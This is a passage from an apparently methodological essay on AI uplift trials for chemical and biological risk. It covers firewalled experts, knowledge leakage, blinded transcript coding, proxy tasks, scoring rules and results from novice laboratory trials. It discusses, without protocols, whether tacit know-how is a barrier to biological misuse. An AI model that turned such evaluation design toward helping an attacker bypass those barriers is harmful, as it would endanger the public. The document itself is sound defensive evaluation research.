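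Tullis and Feder found that the students relied less on their own knowledge as they learned, and that experimentally reducing this reliance did not make their estimates of how hard questions are for other people more accurate. These findings count against the usual explanation, that people rely too heavily on their own knowledge. Before learning an answer, people can judge how hard a question is for others by how hard they find it themselves. Once the question has become easy, they lose that guide and have no replacement for it.

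If this is right, sterner warnings will not help much. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which warnings, instructions to take another person's perspective, and rewards for ignoring one's own knowledge all failed. Firewalled programmers might do better with information about real chemists, such as logs from a few pilot cells whose members cannot program. The logs would show which messages confused those chemists and what they asked the AI. They would have to come from a different task, because logs from the same task could give away solutions.

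### Jurors and forbidden evidence

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to ignore it, and courts have long depended on this instruction. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the judge's instruction did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better, however, if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

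Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to build a better instruction. Their participants read about a killing in a bar fight and learned of an old conviction that the law did not allow the jury to consider. The researchers tested four additions to the judge's instruction:

- the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning the conviction
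- the judge explained why such an old conviction was not very relevant
- jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence
- jurors gave advice to future jurors on how to disregard it.

In the first study, with 322 participants, only the combination of all four additions had a significant effect. The estimated chance of a not-guilty vote rose from 48% with none of the additions to 60% with all of them. But the researchers tested 15 separate and combined effects without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the additions did anything, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 37%.

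A second study with 624 participants compared the full package with the judge's ordinary instruction. The package lowered the odds of conviction, but the difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), and the overall comparison of the four groups was not significant. The old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so the study found no bias for the package to remove. Jurors who received the package convicted less often than jurors who had never heard of the old conviction, so the package may simply have made people more sympathetic to the defendant.

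Organisers of a firewall may as well explain the reason for a rule and ask for a promise to follow it, since both take almost no effort. They could tell the chemists that repairing code from memory would make the AI appear to have an ability it lacks. However, this evidence gives them little reason to expect a large effect.

Sklansky (2013), in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that lawyers and psychologists are too pessimistic about such instructions. Jurors cannot forget evidence on command, but judges ask them only not to use it, which may be possible. An instruction can also be useful even if it works imperfectly. Sklansky would judge it by whether the remaining error adds much to the other imperfections of a jury trial. He also notes that jurors reason together and aloud, which can help them avoid forbidden inferences. Sandberg and colleagues' experiments did not test whether deliberating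 together helps, because their participants decided alone after reading an online summary.

The distinction between forgetting knowledge and not using it is helpful for a firewall, because people can refrain from typing a command they remember. They don't decide to notice that every third run fails, though. Sklansky's standard is also the right one, although it may be harder to meet in an uplift study than in court. If the effect of AI is modest, a small amount of leakage could account for much of it.

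Courts do not always rely on instructions to make jurors disregard evidence. Sklansky cites a Supreme Court ruling that jurors cannot be relied on to use a confession against the defendant who made it while ignoring what it reveals about another defendant. Organisers can likewise decide in advance which knowledge is so important to the task that experts could not be relied on to set it aside when instructed.

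### From short judgments to weeks of teamwork

Most of these experiments tested quick judgments. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire, and each trading period in Camerer and colleagues' markets lasted four minutes. Participants usually had to ignore a single fact and then estimate a probability, a price or a defendant's guilt. Firewalled experts would spend days or weeks solving problems together, and they would have to hold back what they know about a whole field.

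Leakage could be worse in a long project, because there are thousands of small opportunities for it and tired people with a deadline may stop asking where an idea came from. But longer exercises have some safeguards that the experiments lacked. Written requests slow people down, colleagues can object, and organisers can block some actions, for instance by disabling the keyboard for everything except messages to the AI. The experiments are good evidence that people are often unaware of how their knowledge affects their judgment, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how much this would change a working team's score.

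### Whether know-how is really a barrier

Leakage also does more damage when the leaked knowledge is valuable and hard for an attacker to get elsewhere. An attacker can often get isolated facts from a search engine or the AI, so the dispute is mainly about tacit knowledge.

Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell applies to individual skills, such as balancing on a bicycle. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded from published descriptions alone, and all the successful ones had personal contact with people who had already built the laser. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) extended the argument to nuclear weapons, in a paper that the National Security Archive calls the classic exposition. In their view, weapon designers depend on judgment they acquire by working with experienced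 colleagues. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, that judgment could disappear, and later designers would have to reinvent much of it.

Frank made a related point when introducing the Livermore briefings. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer. Many people after the Second World War had believed instead that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. If Frank was right, the knowledge that experts are least able to set aside may also be the most valuable.

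Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people overstate this barrier in biology. Writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They distinguish expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually does not ("weak" tacit knowledge), muscle memory ("somatic"), and knowledge that resides in a group's coordinated work ("communal"). For assessing risk, though, they think it matters more how long each skill takes to learn:

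| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. In the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier, more than half of the novices who had only the internet to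 help them grew human cells, which gives this view some support.

However, many of these students learned from teachers in equipped laboratories, so the numbers show that the skills can be taught but are weaker evidence about people working alone and in secret. Competence at each step also does not guarantee overall success. If a novice gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time, only about 35% of attempts succeed. Trying again helps, but novices who cannot tell which step failed may repeat the mistake, and Jia and colleagues themselves say that diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years to learn.

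They partly anticipate this objection, noting that expert judgment may be hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. Whether it is necessary depends on the task. Neither the evidence from lasers and nuclear weapons nor the number of biology graduates is enough to show whether it is necessary in biology.

The less know-how adds to a team's score, the less its leakage matters. In the earlier worked example, full teams without AI led stripped teams by 2.0 points, and AI raised the stripped teams' score by 1.0. Suppose know-how accounted for 0.2 points of the full teams' lead. Firewalled experts who leaked all of it would then gain about 0.2 points, which is small compared with the 1.0-point uplift from AI. If know-how accounted for 1.5 points, leakage could have a larger effect than the AI. These figures assume that know-how adds as many points with AI as without it. It may add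 more with AI, because experts can use their know-how to catch the AI's mistakes.

The length of the exercise also matters. Suppose the roles on the colour bench are reversed, so that bench chemistry is the missing domain. Experts who already pipette well have an advantage in a six-hour exercise, but a determined beginner could learn the skill in a few weeks. If the attackers of concern have that long to prepare, this leak makes the exercise more realistic. But they could not acquire judgment that takes years to develop. Such judgment also lets experts frame a problem well, ask good questions and notice the AI's errors, and telling them to set it aside can do little to prevent this. For a task that depends on it, organisers should recruit people who never had it.

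## Detecting leaked knowledge and correcting for it

Organisers who cannot find enough such people have to use firewalled experts, and some of the experts' knowledge will leak into the work. The organisers need to find out how much this leakage changes the result, and in which direction.

### How leakage changes the result

The direction depends on whether leakage adds more points to the cells without AI or to those with it.

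Suppose that cells with no knowledge of the missing domain would score 2 without AI and that full teams score 6, so the gap *G* is 4. If AI supplies a share *a* = 0.5 of the missing expertise, it raises the score from 2 to 4, so the true uplift is 2.0 and the true gap closure (uplift divided by gap) is 0.5.

Now let leakage supply a share λ (lambda) of the missing expertise in every firewalled cell, with λ = 0.25. Cells without AI score 2 + λG, which is 3. In cells with AI, some of the leaked knowledge duplicates what the AI supplies. If the two overlap independently, so that AI is as likely to supply a leaked item as any other, these cells still lack (1 − *a*)(1 − λ) of the expertise, or 0.375. They fall short of the full teams by 0.375 × 4 = 1.5 points and score 4.5. The exercise then gives:

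- Uplift = *a*(1 − λ)G = 0.5 × 0.75 × 4 = 1.5
- Gap = (1 − λ)G = 0.75 × 4 = 3
- Gap closure = 1.5 / 3 = *a* = 0.5

The uplift is too low by a quarter, but the closure is correct because leakage has shrunk the uplift and the gap in the same proportion. This would be a good reason to rely on closure if the overlap were always independent. Other kinds of overlap give different results:

| Kind of leakage (λ = 0.25) | Score without AI | Score with AI | Uplift | Gap closure |
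|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Independent of what AI supplies | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Only things AI also supplies | 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Only things AI does not supply | 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Independent, but also raises *a* to 0.7 | 3 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.70 |

Facts that experts recall from memory probably belong mostly in the third row, since AI systems know many facts. In the last row, experts' judgment helps them catch the AI's errors, so they get more out of it than a real single-domain attacker would, and both measures are too high. If *a* rose only to about 0.67, uplift would be exactly 2.0 by coincidence, but closure would still be too high.

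The calculation assumes that λ is the same with and without AI, that the full teams' score is accurate, and that every share of the expertise is worth the same number of points. The last assumption is doubtful for the colour bench, where one missing import statement can stop all progress. Organisers therefore have to test which way their own result is biased, because the formula cannot show it.

### Testing knowledge beforehand

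The first check is to test what each participant knows about the missing domain. Recruiters use such a test to turn people away, but with firewalled experts it is used to list the knowledge that could leak into their work. For example, if a chemist already knows the robot arm's command language, coders reviewing the chemist's work can later look for those commands.

Lawyers have a similar problem when a company wants to build a product without using a competitor's secrets. They usually solve it with *clean-room development*, in which the developers work without access to the protected information. In the 1980s, for example, one team at Phoenix Technologies studied the IBM PC's built-in software and described what it did. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, then wrote a compatible version from the description.

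The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide from a legal research institute, suggests giving developers a questionnaire about their past exposure. It distinguishes experience with industry-standard technologies, which can help show that a developer worked independently, from experience with the competitor's own technology, which may be a reason to exclude the developer. Organisers of the colour bench could likewise ask separately about experience with general computing and with programming laboratory robots.

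Participants should take the test before random assignment, so that whether they get AI cannot affect their answers. The test should include some practical work, such as finding the fault in a short program unrelated to the task, because people can often do things they would not think to list. Even a good test shows only what participants could have used, and an expert who scores high may still follow the rules and not use that knowledge. The test may also miss a useful habit that a low-scoring expert picked up from colleagues.

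### Recording where each claim came from

During the exercise, participants should give a source for every claim, decision or line of code that belongs to the missing domain. The source might be a numbered message from the AI, a page of a manual, a test result from the request channel, or the participant's own memory. The Livermore physicists worked under a similar rule. The Sedona Conference recommends that clean-room developers keep a log of the documents, articles and products they consult, but says they may not need a separate one if the company's ordinary systems already record this. Automatic records are also better for an uplift study. If participants had to keep logs by hand, cells without AI would spend more time on paperwork than cells with AI, whose conversations the computer saves anyway.

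Organisers using a simple log would still credit the AI with ideas that participants put into their own questions. They can prevent this by assigning each idea to the source where it first appeared. For example, if a programmer suspects a timing fault and writes "timing" before the word appears in any reply or manual page they have opened, the idea came from the programmer.

This rule still misses a well-chosen question that contains no technical idea. Asking participants why they chose each question helps a little, but Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight suggest that they may not know.

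#### What the organisers send in

Information from staff needs a record too. Clean rooms sometimes have a *monitor*, who reads everything before it reaches the developers and sends back anything that contains protected information. The Sedona Conference notes that an outside monitor is more independent but may not recognise the protected information, while an insider will recognise it but may be biased, or seem so. For the colour bench, a programmer from another institution would be a reasonable compromise, since a monitor who cannot program would miss most leaks of programming knowledge.

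The monitor should also check the task description and the information pack for hints. The guide suggests requiring whoever writes a clean-room specification to link each requirement to public information or to know-how the company had already documented. Organisers could do the same for each sentence of the instructions.

#### Unauthorised use of AI

Cells assigned to work without AI may also use it secretly, which raises the baseline much as leakage does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, and that people who know each other or work in the same place may share information. A source log will not reveal this if participants lie.

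Participants' behaviour might reveal that they used AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 31% of the control group left the task page at some point. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the group. They suspected another 7% because the length of their text changed abruptly, by about as much as it did among people using the assistant provided in the experiment. A sudden block of code on the colour bench would be similarly suspicious, although the participant may have copied it from a manual.

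In the group with access, 84% used the assistant, so the two groups differed in AI use by about 70 percentage points rather than 100. The researchers kept everyone in their assigned group and noted that this makes their estimates conservative. Analysts can also estimate the effect on people who use AI only when assigned to it by dividing the measured effect by the difference in use. An uplift of 1.5 divided by 0.7, for example, would become about 2.1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting this figure only as a secondary check. The division assumes that being assigned AI affects the score only through using it, which would be false if, for example, cells without AI became discouraged and stopped trying.

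### Coding the transcripts

After the exercise, people who know the missing domain should read the transcripts and mark knowledge that the permitted sources do not explain. These coders should not know which cells had AI, because expectations affect expert judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of handwriting experts, who are more likely to attribute a signature to a suspect if they have heard that the suspect confessed.

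Hiding the study arm from coders is difficult when half of the transcripts contain conversations with an AI system. One solution is for an assistant to extract every claim, question and decision about the missing domain and rewrite each in the same short form, such as "checked whether the arm had stopped before dispensing". The coders see these extracts first and the sources later.

#### Showing evidence in stages

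Forensic scientists call this kind of procedure *linear sequential unmasking*. Examiners first study the evidence from the crime scene and write down its features. They see the suspect's fingerprints or other reference material only afterward. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure also limits how far examiners may change their first judgment and requires them to document any changes.

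The best-known reason for it is a mistake by FBI fingerprint examiners, who said they were completely certain that a print linked to the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, when it did not. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory adopted a more linear approach at least partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in the case. Examiners who look back and forth between two prints can start to see features of one in the other. Coders who read the AI's reply alongside a participant's question could make a similar mistake, because a question seems much less clever once the answer is visible.

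An expanded version of the method helps decide what examiners should see and when. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2022), from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, describes a worksheet for rating each piece of information from 1 to 5 on its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. For transcript coding, a cell's final score is highly biasing and irrelevant, so coders should never see it. The AI's replies are biasing but relevant, so coders should first judge whether an extract requires programming knowledge, then open the source and judge whether it explains the extract, and record both judgments.

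Forensic examiners can also use an *evidence line-up*, in which they pick the right match from a set that includes decoys. Organisers could mix the firewalled cells' extracts with extracts from real programmers and from chemists who cannot program. If coders mark knowledge as leaked in the chemists' extracts almost as often as in the firewalled cells' extracts, the marks are weak evidence of leakage.

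At least two coders should read every extract. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests setting a minimum level of agreement between raters, for example an intraclass correlation above 0.70. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Even when agreement is high, all the coders may share the same error. For example, because of the curse of knowledge, coders who are programmers may all wrongly think that a question is beyond a chemist.

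#### Checking that coders were blind

Coders may still guess which cells had AI, perhaps from the number of extracts. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials never measure whether their blinding worked. Measuring this takes little work. After the first stage, each coder guesses the arm of every transcript or answers "don't know", and the analyst calculates a *blinding index* from these answers.

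*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares three ways to measure whether blinding worked. The Bang index is the most useful here because it gives a separate figure for each arm, the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. It is 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, 1 if every guess is right and −1 if every guess is wrong. Suppose coders judge 16 transcripts from cells with AI and get 10 right and 3 wrong, with 3 answers of "don't know". The index is (10 − 3) / 16, or 0.44. This is above both informal limits in use, 0.2 and 0.3, so the blinding has failed.

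One of their examples shows why the index should be read for both arms. In a trial of acupuncture, patients could hardly tell the real treatment from the sham, because almost all of them thought theirs was real. All 42 patients who received the real treatment guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1 and, read alone, would suggest that blinding had failed. Of the 21 who received the sham, 19 also thought it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. Coders who believe that every competent transcript came from a cell with AI would produce the same pattern.

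Another of their examples is encouraging for uplift studies. Cardiologists reviewed initial readings of ultrasound scans without being told whether AI or a human sonographer had made them. For the AI's readings, they guessed the source correctly 32% of the time and incorrectly 25%, and otherwise said they did not know. The index was 0.07 for the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers'. Medical readings are short and standardised, which is a reason to make the extracts that way too.

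Muñoz Laguna and colleagues prefer confidence intervals to fixed limits, and they caution that it is still hard to estimate how much bias people's guesses cause. Organisers who found an index of 0.44 would have reason to distrust the coding, but they could not work out from the index how to correct it.

Even perfectly blinded coders will miss leakage that experts don't voice, such as when an expert ignores a bad suggestion from the AI or keeps going because the problem looks solvable.

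### Comparing experts with people who never learned

The last check can detect some of this invisible leakage. Organisers recruit a small *yardstick group* with the retained skill who really lack the missing one, and give them the same task without AI. In the example, chemists who have never programmed score 2, firewalled programmers score 3 and full teams score 6, so the estimate of λ is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25.

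An American copyright case of the 1980s used one person as its standard of comparison. The chip maker Intel accused its Japanese rival NEC of copying its microcode, the basic instructions built into a processor. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel pointed to similar errors in both versions, the unusual speed of NEC's work and what it considered inadequate documentation. Coders checking an exercise for leaked knowledge could look for the same three signs. NEC argued as a fallback that the hardware left programmers so little choice that any two versions would look alike.

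To test this, NEC hired an engineer to write a new version from the hardware specifications, without access to either company's microcode. Tech Monitor reported that NEC found the result very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. The judge ruled that Intel had failed to prove infringement. The new version was useful because it showed how much similarity could arise without copying. On the colour bench, if chemists who cannot program also ask whether the arm has stopped moving, asking that question is not evidence of leakage. But NEC and Intel disagreed about how similar the code was, so organisers should decide how to measure similarity before they see any results.

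One engineer, or a few cells, gives an imprecise yardstick. Suppose the main arms have 16 cells each and a standard error of 0.25, while the yardstick group has four cells and a standard error of 0.5. The delta method then gives λ a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.47. If the overlap is independent, analysts can correct the uplift by dividing it by 1 − λ. This raises the measured 1.5 to the true value of 2.0, but values of λ across that interval would give corrected uplifts from 1.5 to 2.8.

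The correction can also increase the error. If leaked judgment has raised *a* to 0.7, the measured uplift is 2.1, and dividing by 0.75 gives 2.8, but the true figure is still 2.0. Analysts should therefore test whether the experts use AI better than the yardstick group does before applying the correction.

Organisers could give AI to a second yardstick group and compare closures. But with four cells in each yardstick group, the difference between closures of 0.5 and 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.17, so the comparison would probably not detect it. A separate short test is more practical because each person makes many judgments in an hour. Organisers show firewalled experts and untrained chemists the same 20 AI answers, half of which contain errors, and count the errors each person catches. The experts take the test under the firewall's rules. If the experts catch far more errors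 than the chemists, uplift and closure may both be too high. The test covers only one way in which expertise makes AI more useful, and it may make people unusually suspicious.

The yardstick group, like any stripped team, may differ from the experts in more than the missing skill. If its members score lower for other reasons, the estimate of λ will be too high.

### Deciding in advance what to do about leaks

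Organisers will find some leaks, and by then they will usually have a preference about the result. They should therefore write down the consequences before the exercise starts. The Sedona Conference lists remedies for a contaminated clean room that range from isolating the documents, through removing the people who were exposed, to starting again with a new team. The choice depends partly on how important the information was and on whether it affected the whole project or a separable part. A similar scale for an uplift study might be:

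| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A step relied on missing-domain knowledge with no permitted source, and no later step depends on it | Remove the credit for that step |
| Later steps do depend on it | Return the cell to its last clean version, or remove the credit for the later steps too |
| A participant hid disqualifying training before random assignment | Exclude the cell from all analyses |
| Somebody gave the cell important help during the exercise | Keep the cell in the main analysis and publish a second analysis without it |
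| Coders cannot settle where important steps came from | Report a range instead of a single estimate |

The third and fourth rows deliberately differ. Training that a participant had before assignment cannot depend on whether the cell later received AI, so excluding the cell is fair as long as organisers investigate everyone's background equally thoroughly. Excluding cells for leaks during the exercise would be unfair, because these leaks are easier to notice in cells without AI. An unexplained line of code stands out in those cells, but in cells with AI people will assume that the AI wrote it.

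Suppose ten cells without AI average 3.0, because two leaky cells score 5 and the other eight average 2.5. Cells with AI average 4.5. Excluding the two leaky cells raises the uplift from 1.5 to 2.0. But if two cells with AI leaked just as much and nobody noticed, the analysts have corrected only one arm, and 2.0 may overstate the uplift. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the result depends on the exclusions. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this, and also that the people who review violations not know which arm they are judging.

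To calculate a range, graders score every cell twice, once with credit for all the doubtful steps and once with none. If cells without AI average 3.0 with that credit and 2.6 without it, and cells with AI average 4.5 and 4.1, the uplift could be as low as 4.1 − 3.0 = 1.1 or as high as 4.5 − 2.6 = 1.9. Sampling error widens the range. The range covers only the doubtful steps that coders noticed, so it will be too narrow if much of the leakage was undetectable.

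A one-sided bound is sometimes more informative. If organisers have good evidence that leakage helped cells without AI at least as much as cells with it, they can report an uplift of "at least 1.5", subject to sampling error. The error-catching test can support this claim but cannot establish it alone. If the experts caught many more errors than the chemists, organisers should drop the claim.

Organisers also need to decide how much leakage is too much to correct for. For example, they might decide that if coders find serious leaks in more than a third of the cells in any arm, they will report the result as applying to experts with partial knowledge of the missing domain. Some of these people may be dangerous, but an estimate for them does not answer the original question about people who lack that knowledge.

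## Setting the task, giving access to AI and scoring the work

Keeping the missing expertise out of the cells is useful only if the task requires that expertise and the scoring doesn't let strong work in one field make up for failure in the other. What a finding of no uplift means also depends on the terms on which participants use AI.

### Choosing a safe task that needs both fields

Organisers cannot ask people to build a weapon, so they set a *proxy task*, a harmless job that calls for the same kinds of skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, lists five properties of a good one, in order of importance:

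- *Safe*: no likely mistake creates a hazard, even by combining materials that are harmless separately.
- *Resolving*: few or none of the people without AI can finish it.
- *Representative*: it resembles what the attacker in question would have to do, with equipment that attacker could get.
- *Segmented*: people who fail one part can still attempt the next.
- *Objective*: the outcome depends as little as possible on an observer's judgment.

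The Los Alamos trial left AI little room to make a difference, because more than half of the control group could finish the task. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Given two attempts, four people with AI and three without it completed all the steps, but a final chemical test found the protein for only three of the four and two of the three. With five people in each group, these differences mean very little, and staff had also offered help to anyone who was stuck.

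For a stripped team, the resolving property has two parts, because a task is useless if either everybody or nobody can finish it. Full teams without AI should mostly succeed where stripped teams without AI mostly fail. Organisers can check this by piloting the task with a few cells of each kind. On the colour bench, a pilot might show that chemists can run the whole job from the instrument maker's menus without writing any code. Removing the menus would make the task less realistic, so it would be better to set a job that the menus cannot do.

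The Los Alamos paper suggests making an easy task harder with mislabelled samples, incomplete supplies or a short deadline. These changes are poorly suited to measuring how far AI replaces a missing specialty. A mislabelled bottle, for example, tests alertness, and the programmer on the full team would be no better at spotting it than anyone else.

Another way to make a task safe is to give it a protective goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, describes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in using language models. Two teams had plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from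 the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That may be right, but every team had AI (S1 and F1 in the notation used earlier, without S0 or F0), so the exercise can't show how far apart the teams would have been without the model. The task may have needed less plant pathology than its designers thought. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion considered the task impossible without the model, but such opinions are a weak substitute for a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

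### Scoring the hand-over

A *hand-over* is the point where one field's output becomes the other's input. Suppose the chemists on the colour bench write their recipe in millilitres and the program reads the numbers as microlitres. A chemist marking the recipe and a programmer marking the code could both give full marks, even though the beaker would receive only a thousandth of the intended volume.

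The hand-over therefore needs its own score. Before the exercise, specialists from both fields can list what each side needs from the other, such as units, permitted ranges, the order of operations and a way to recognise a failed run. Each item earns a point if it arrives in a usable form. A stricter test is to give the chemists' specification to a programmer who has never met them and count how many corrections it needs before it works. A chemist should check the programmers' work in the same way, since a program may run perfectly and still not return the readings needed to choose the next mixture.

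In a stripped team, experts hand work over to the AI instead of to a specialist, and there is some evidence that this is a weak point. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could choose suitable software for biological research. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, but all did worse when it described a scenario in which the tool had to fit into a wider piece of work. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse. When the models went on to operate two of the tools, adding biological detail to the request did not reliably help. Experts in the retained domain may therefore have a lot of information the AI needs but not know which parts to pass on.

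Splitting a task into stages conflicts with testing the hand-over between them. If organisers supply a working input at the start of every stage, no team's own output ever has to fit the next stage. One solution is for organisers to have each team carry its own work through to the end once, record that score, and only then supply working inputs for a second pass through the separate stages.

### Combining the scores

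Suppose a team of chemists scores 8 out of 10 for chemistry and 2 for software. The average is 5. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is √16 = 4. A weakest-step score is simply the lower of the two, 2. The three rules differ in how far they let chemistry make up for software, and this affects how much uplift an exercise finds:

| Team | Chemistry, software | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest step |
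|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped, no AI | 8, 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Stripped, AI improves software | 8, 5 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Stripped, AI improves chemistry | 10, 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Full, no AI | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When AI improves the software, gap closure is 0.50 by the average, 0.58 by the geometric mean and 0.50 by the weakest step, so the choice of rule hardly matters. When AI improves only the chemistry, closure by the same three rules is 0.33, 0.12 and 0. By the average, the AI appears to replace a third of the missing programmer's contribution, even though the software is no better.

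The right rule for combining the scores depends on how the task fails. If the whole task fails when the program doesn't run, the score for the weakest step is the best guide. If good chemistry can partly make up for clumsy software, perhaps because a skilled first guess leaves fewer mixtures to try, the geometric mean is more reasonable. RAND used it for its attack plans. But the geometric mean depends on where the scale starts, and if the scale includes 0, a single zero makes the overall score zero.

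The weakest-step score tends to be too low, because it often picks out a step that the graders happened to mark too harshly. If two steps both deserve 5 and the marks have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower mark will average about 4.4. With ten such steps, the lowest will average about 3.5. This lowers the scores of full teams more than those of stripped teams, whose weakest step is usually obvious, so the measured gap between them is too small. Using several graders for each step reduces the problem.

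Analysts should also find each cell's weakest step before averaging across cells. If one cell scores 8 on the first step and 2 on the second, and another scores 2 and 8, both steps average 5, even though each cell's weakest step limited its overall result to 2.

Work can be scored with both a points total and a count of fatal errors, as Anthropic did in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background spent up to 16 hours writing a virology laboratory protocol. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six with only the internet. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude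 Opus 4.6. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures.

The points total showed clear uplift, but scoring by the weakest step showed none, since every protocol would have failed. The points total gives some warning of what a slightly better model, or a little outside help, might add, while the weakest-step score shows what these people could have achieved with this model. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists' own training added little that the graders could detect.

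### Desk work and hands-on work

All of that work was done on paper. Anthropic itself stresses that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, and results from the two largest public trials with novices also suggest this.

Zhang and colleagues tested desk work with eight sets of biology tasks. Across all eight, they report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The effect is large, but the novices often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, AI alone scored 0.605 and novices with AI scored 0.422.

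In the eight-week trial, 153 novices did hands-on laboratory work. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.76).

The secondary results were a little more favourable to AI. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. No other task showed a significant difference. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anybody who reaches a late step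 has already passed the early ones, so the comparisons largely repeat one another. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the data, the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because only nine people finished in total and AI could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and the results do rule out an effect that large. The trial also didn't fully test hand-overs, because the organisers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so nobody had to use what they had assembled themselves.

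#### What went wrong in the laboratory

Many readers took the result as a sign that a lack of practical know-how was holding the novices back. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation for part of it. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Participants first did the desk work of choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. They then had to join the pieces at the bench.

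Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and 12 of them succeeded. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The original analysis made lab work look like the obstacle because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, though many of them had ordered several pieces of DNA that included the right ones.

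More than half of those who started therefore had no chance of succeeding by the time they began lab work, partly because the AI had given wrong advice. The original measure missed this because it recorded what people ordered instead of what they carried over to the bench. A hand-over score should catch this kind of error.

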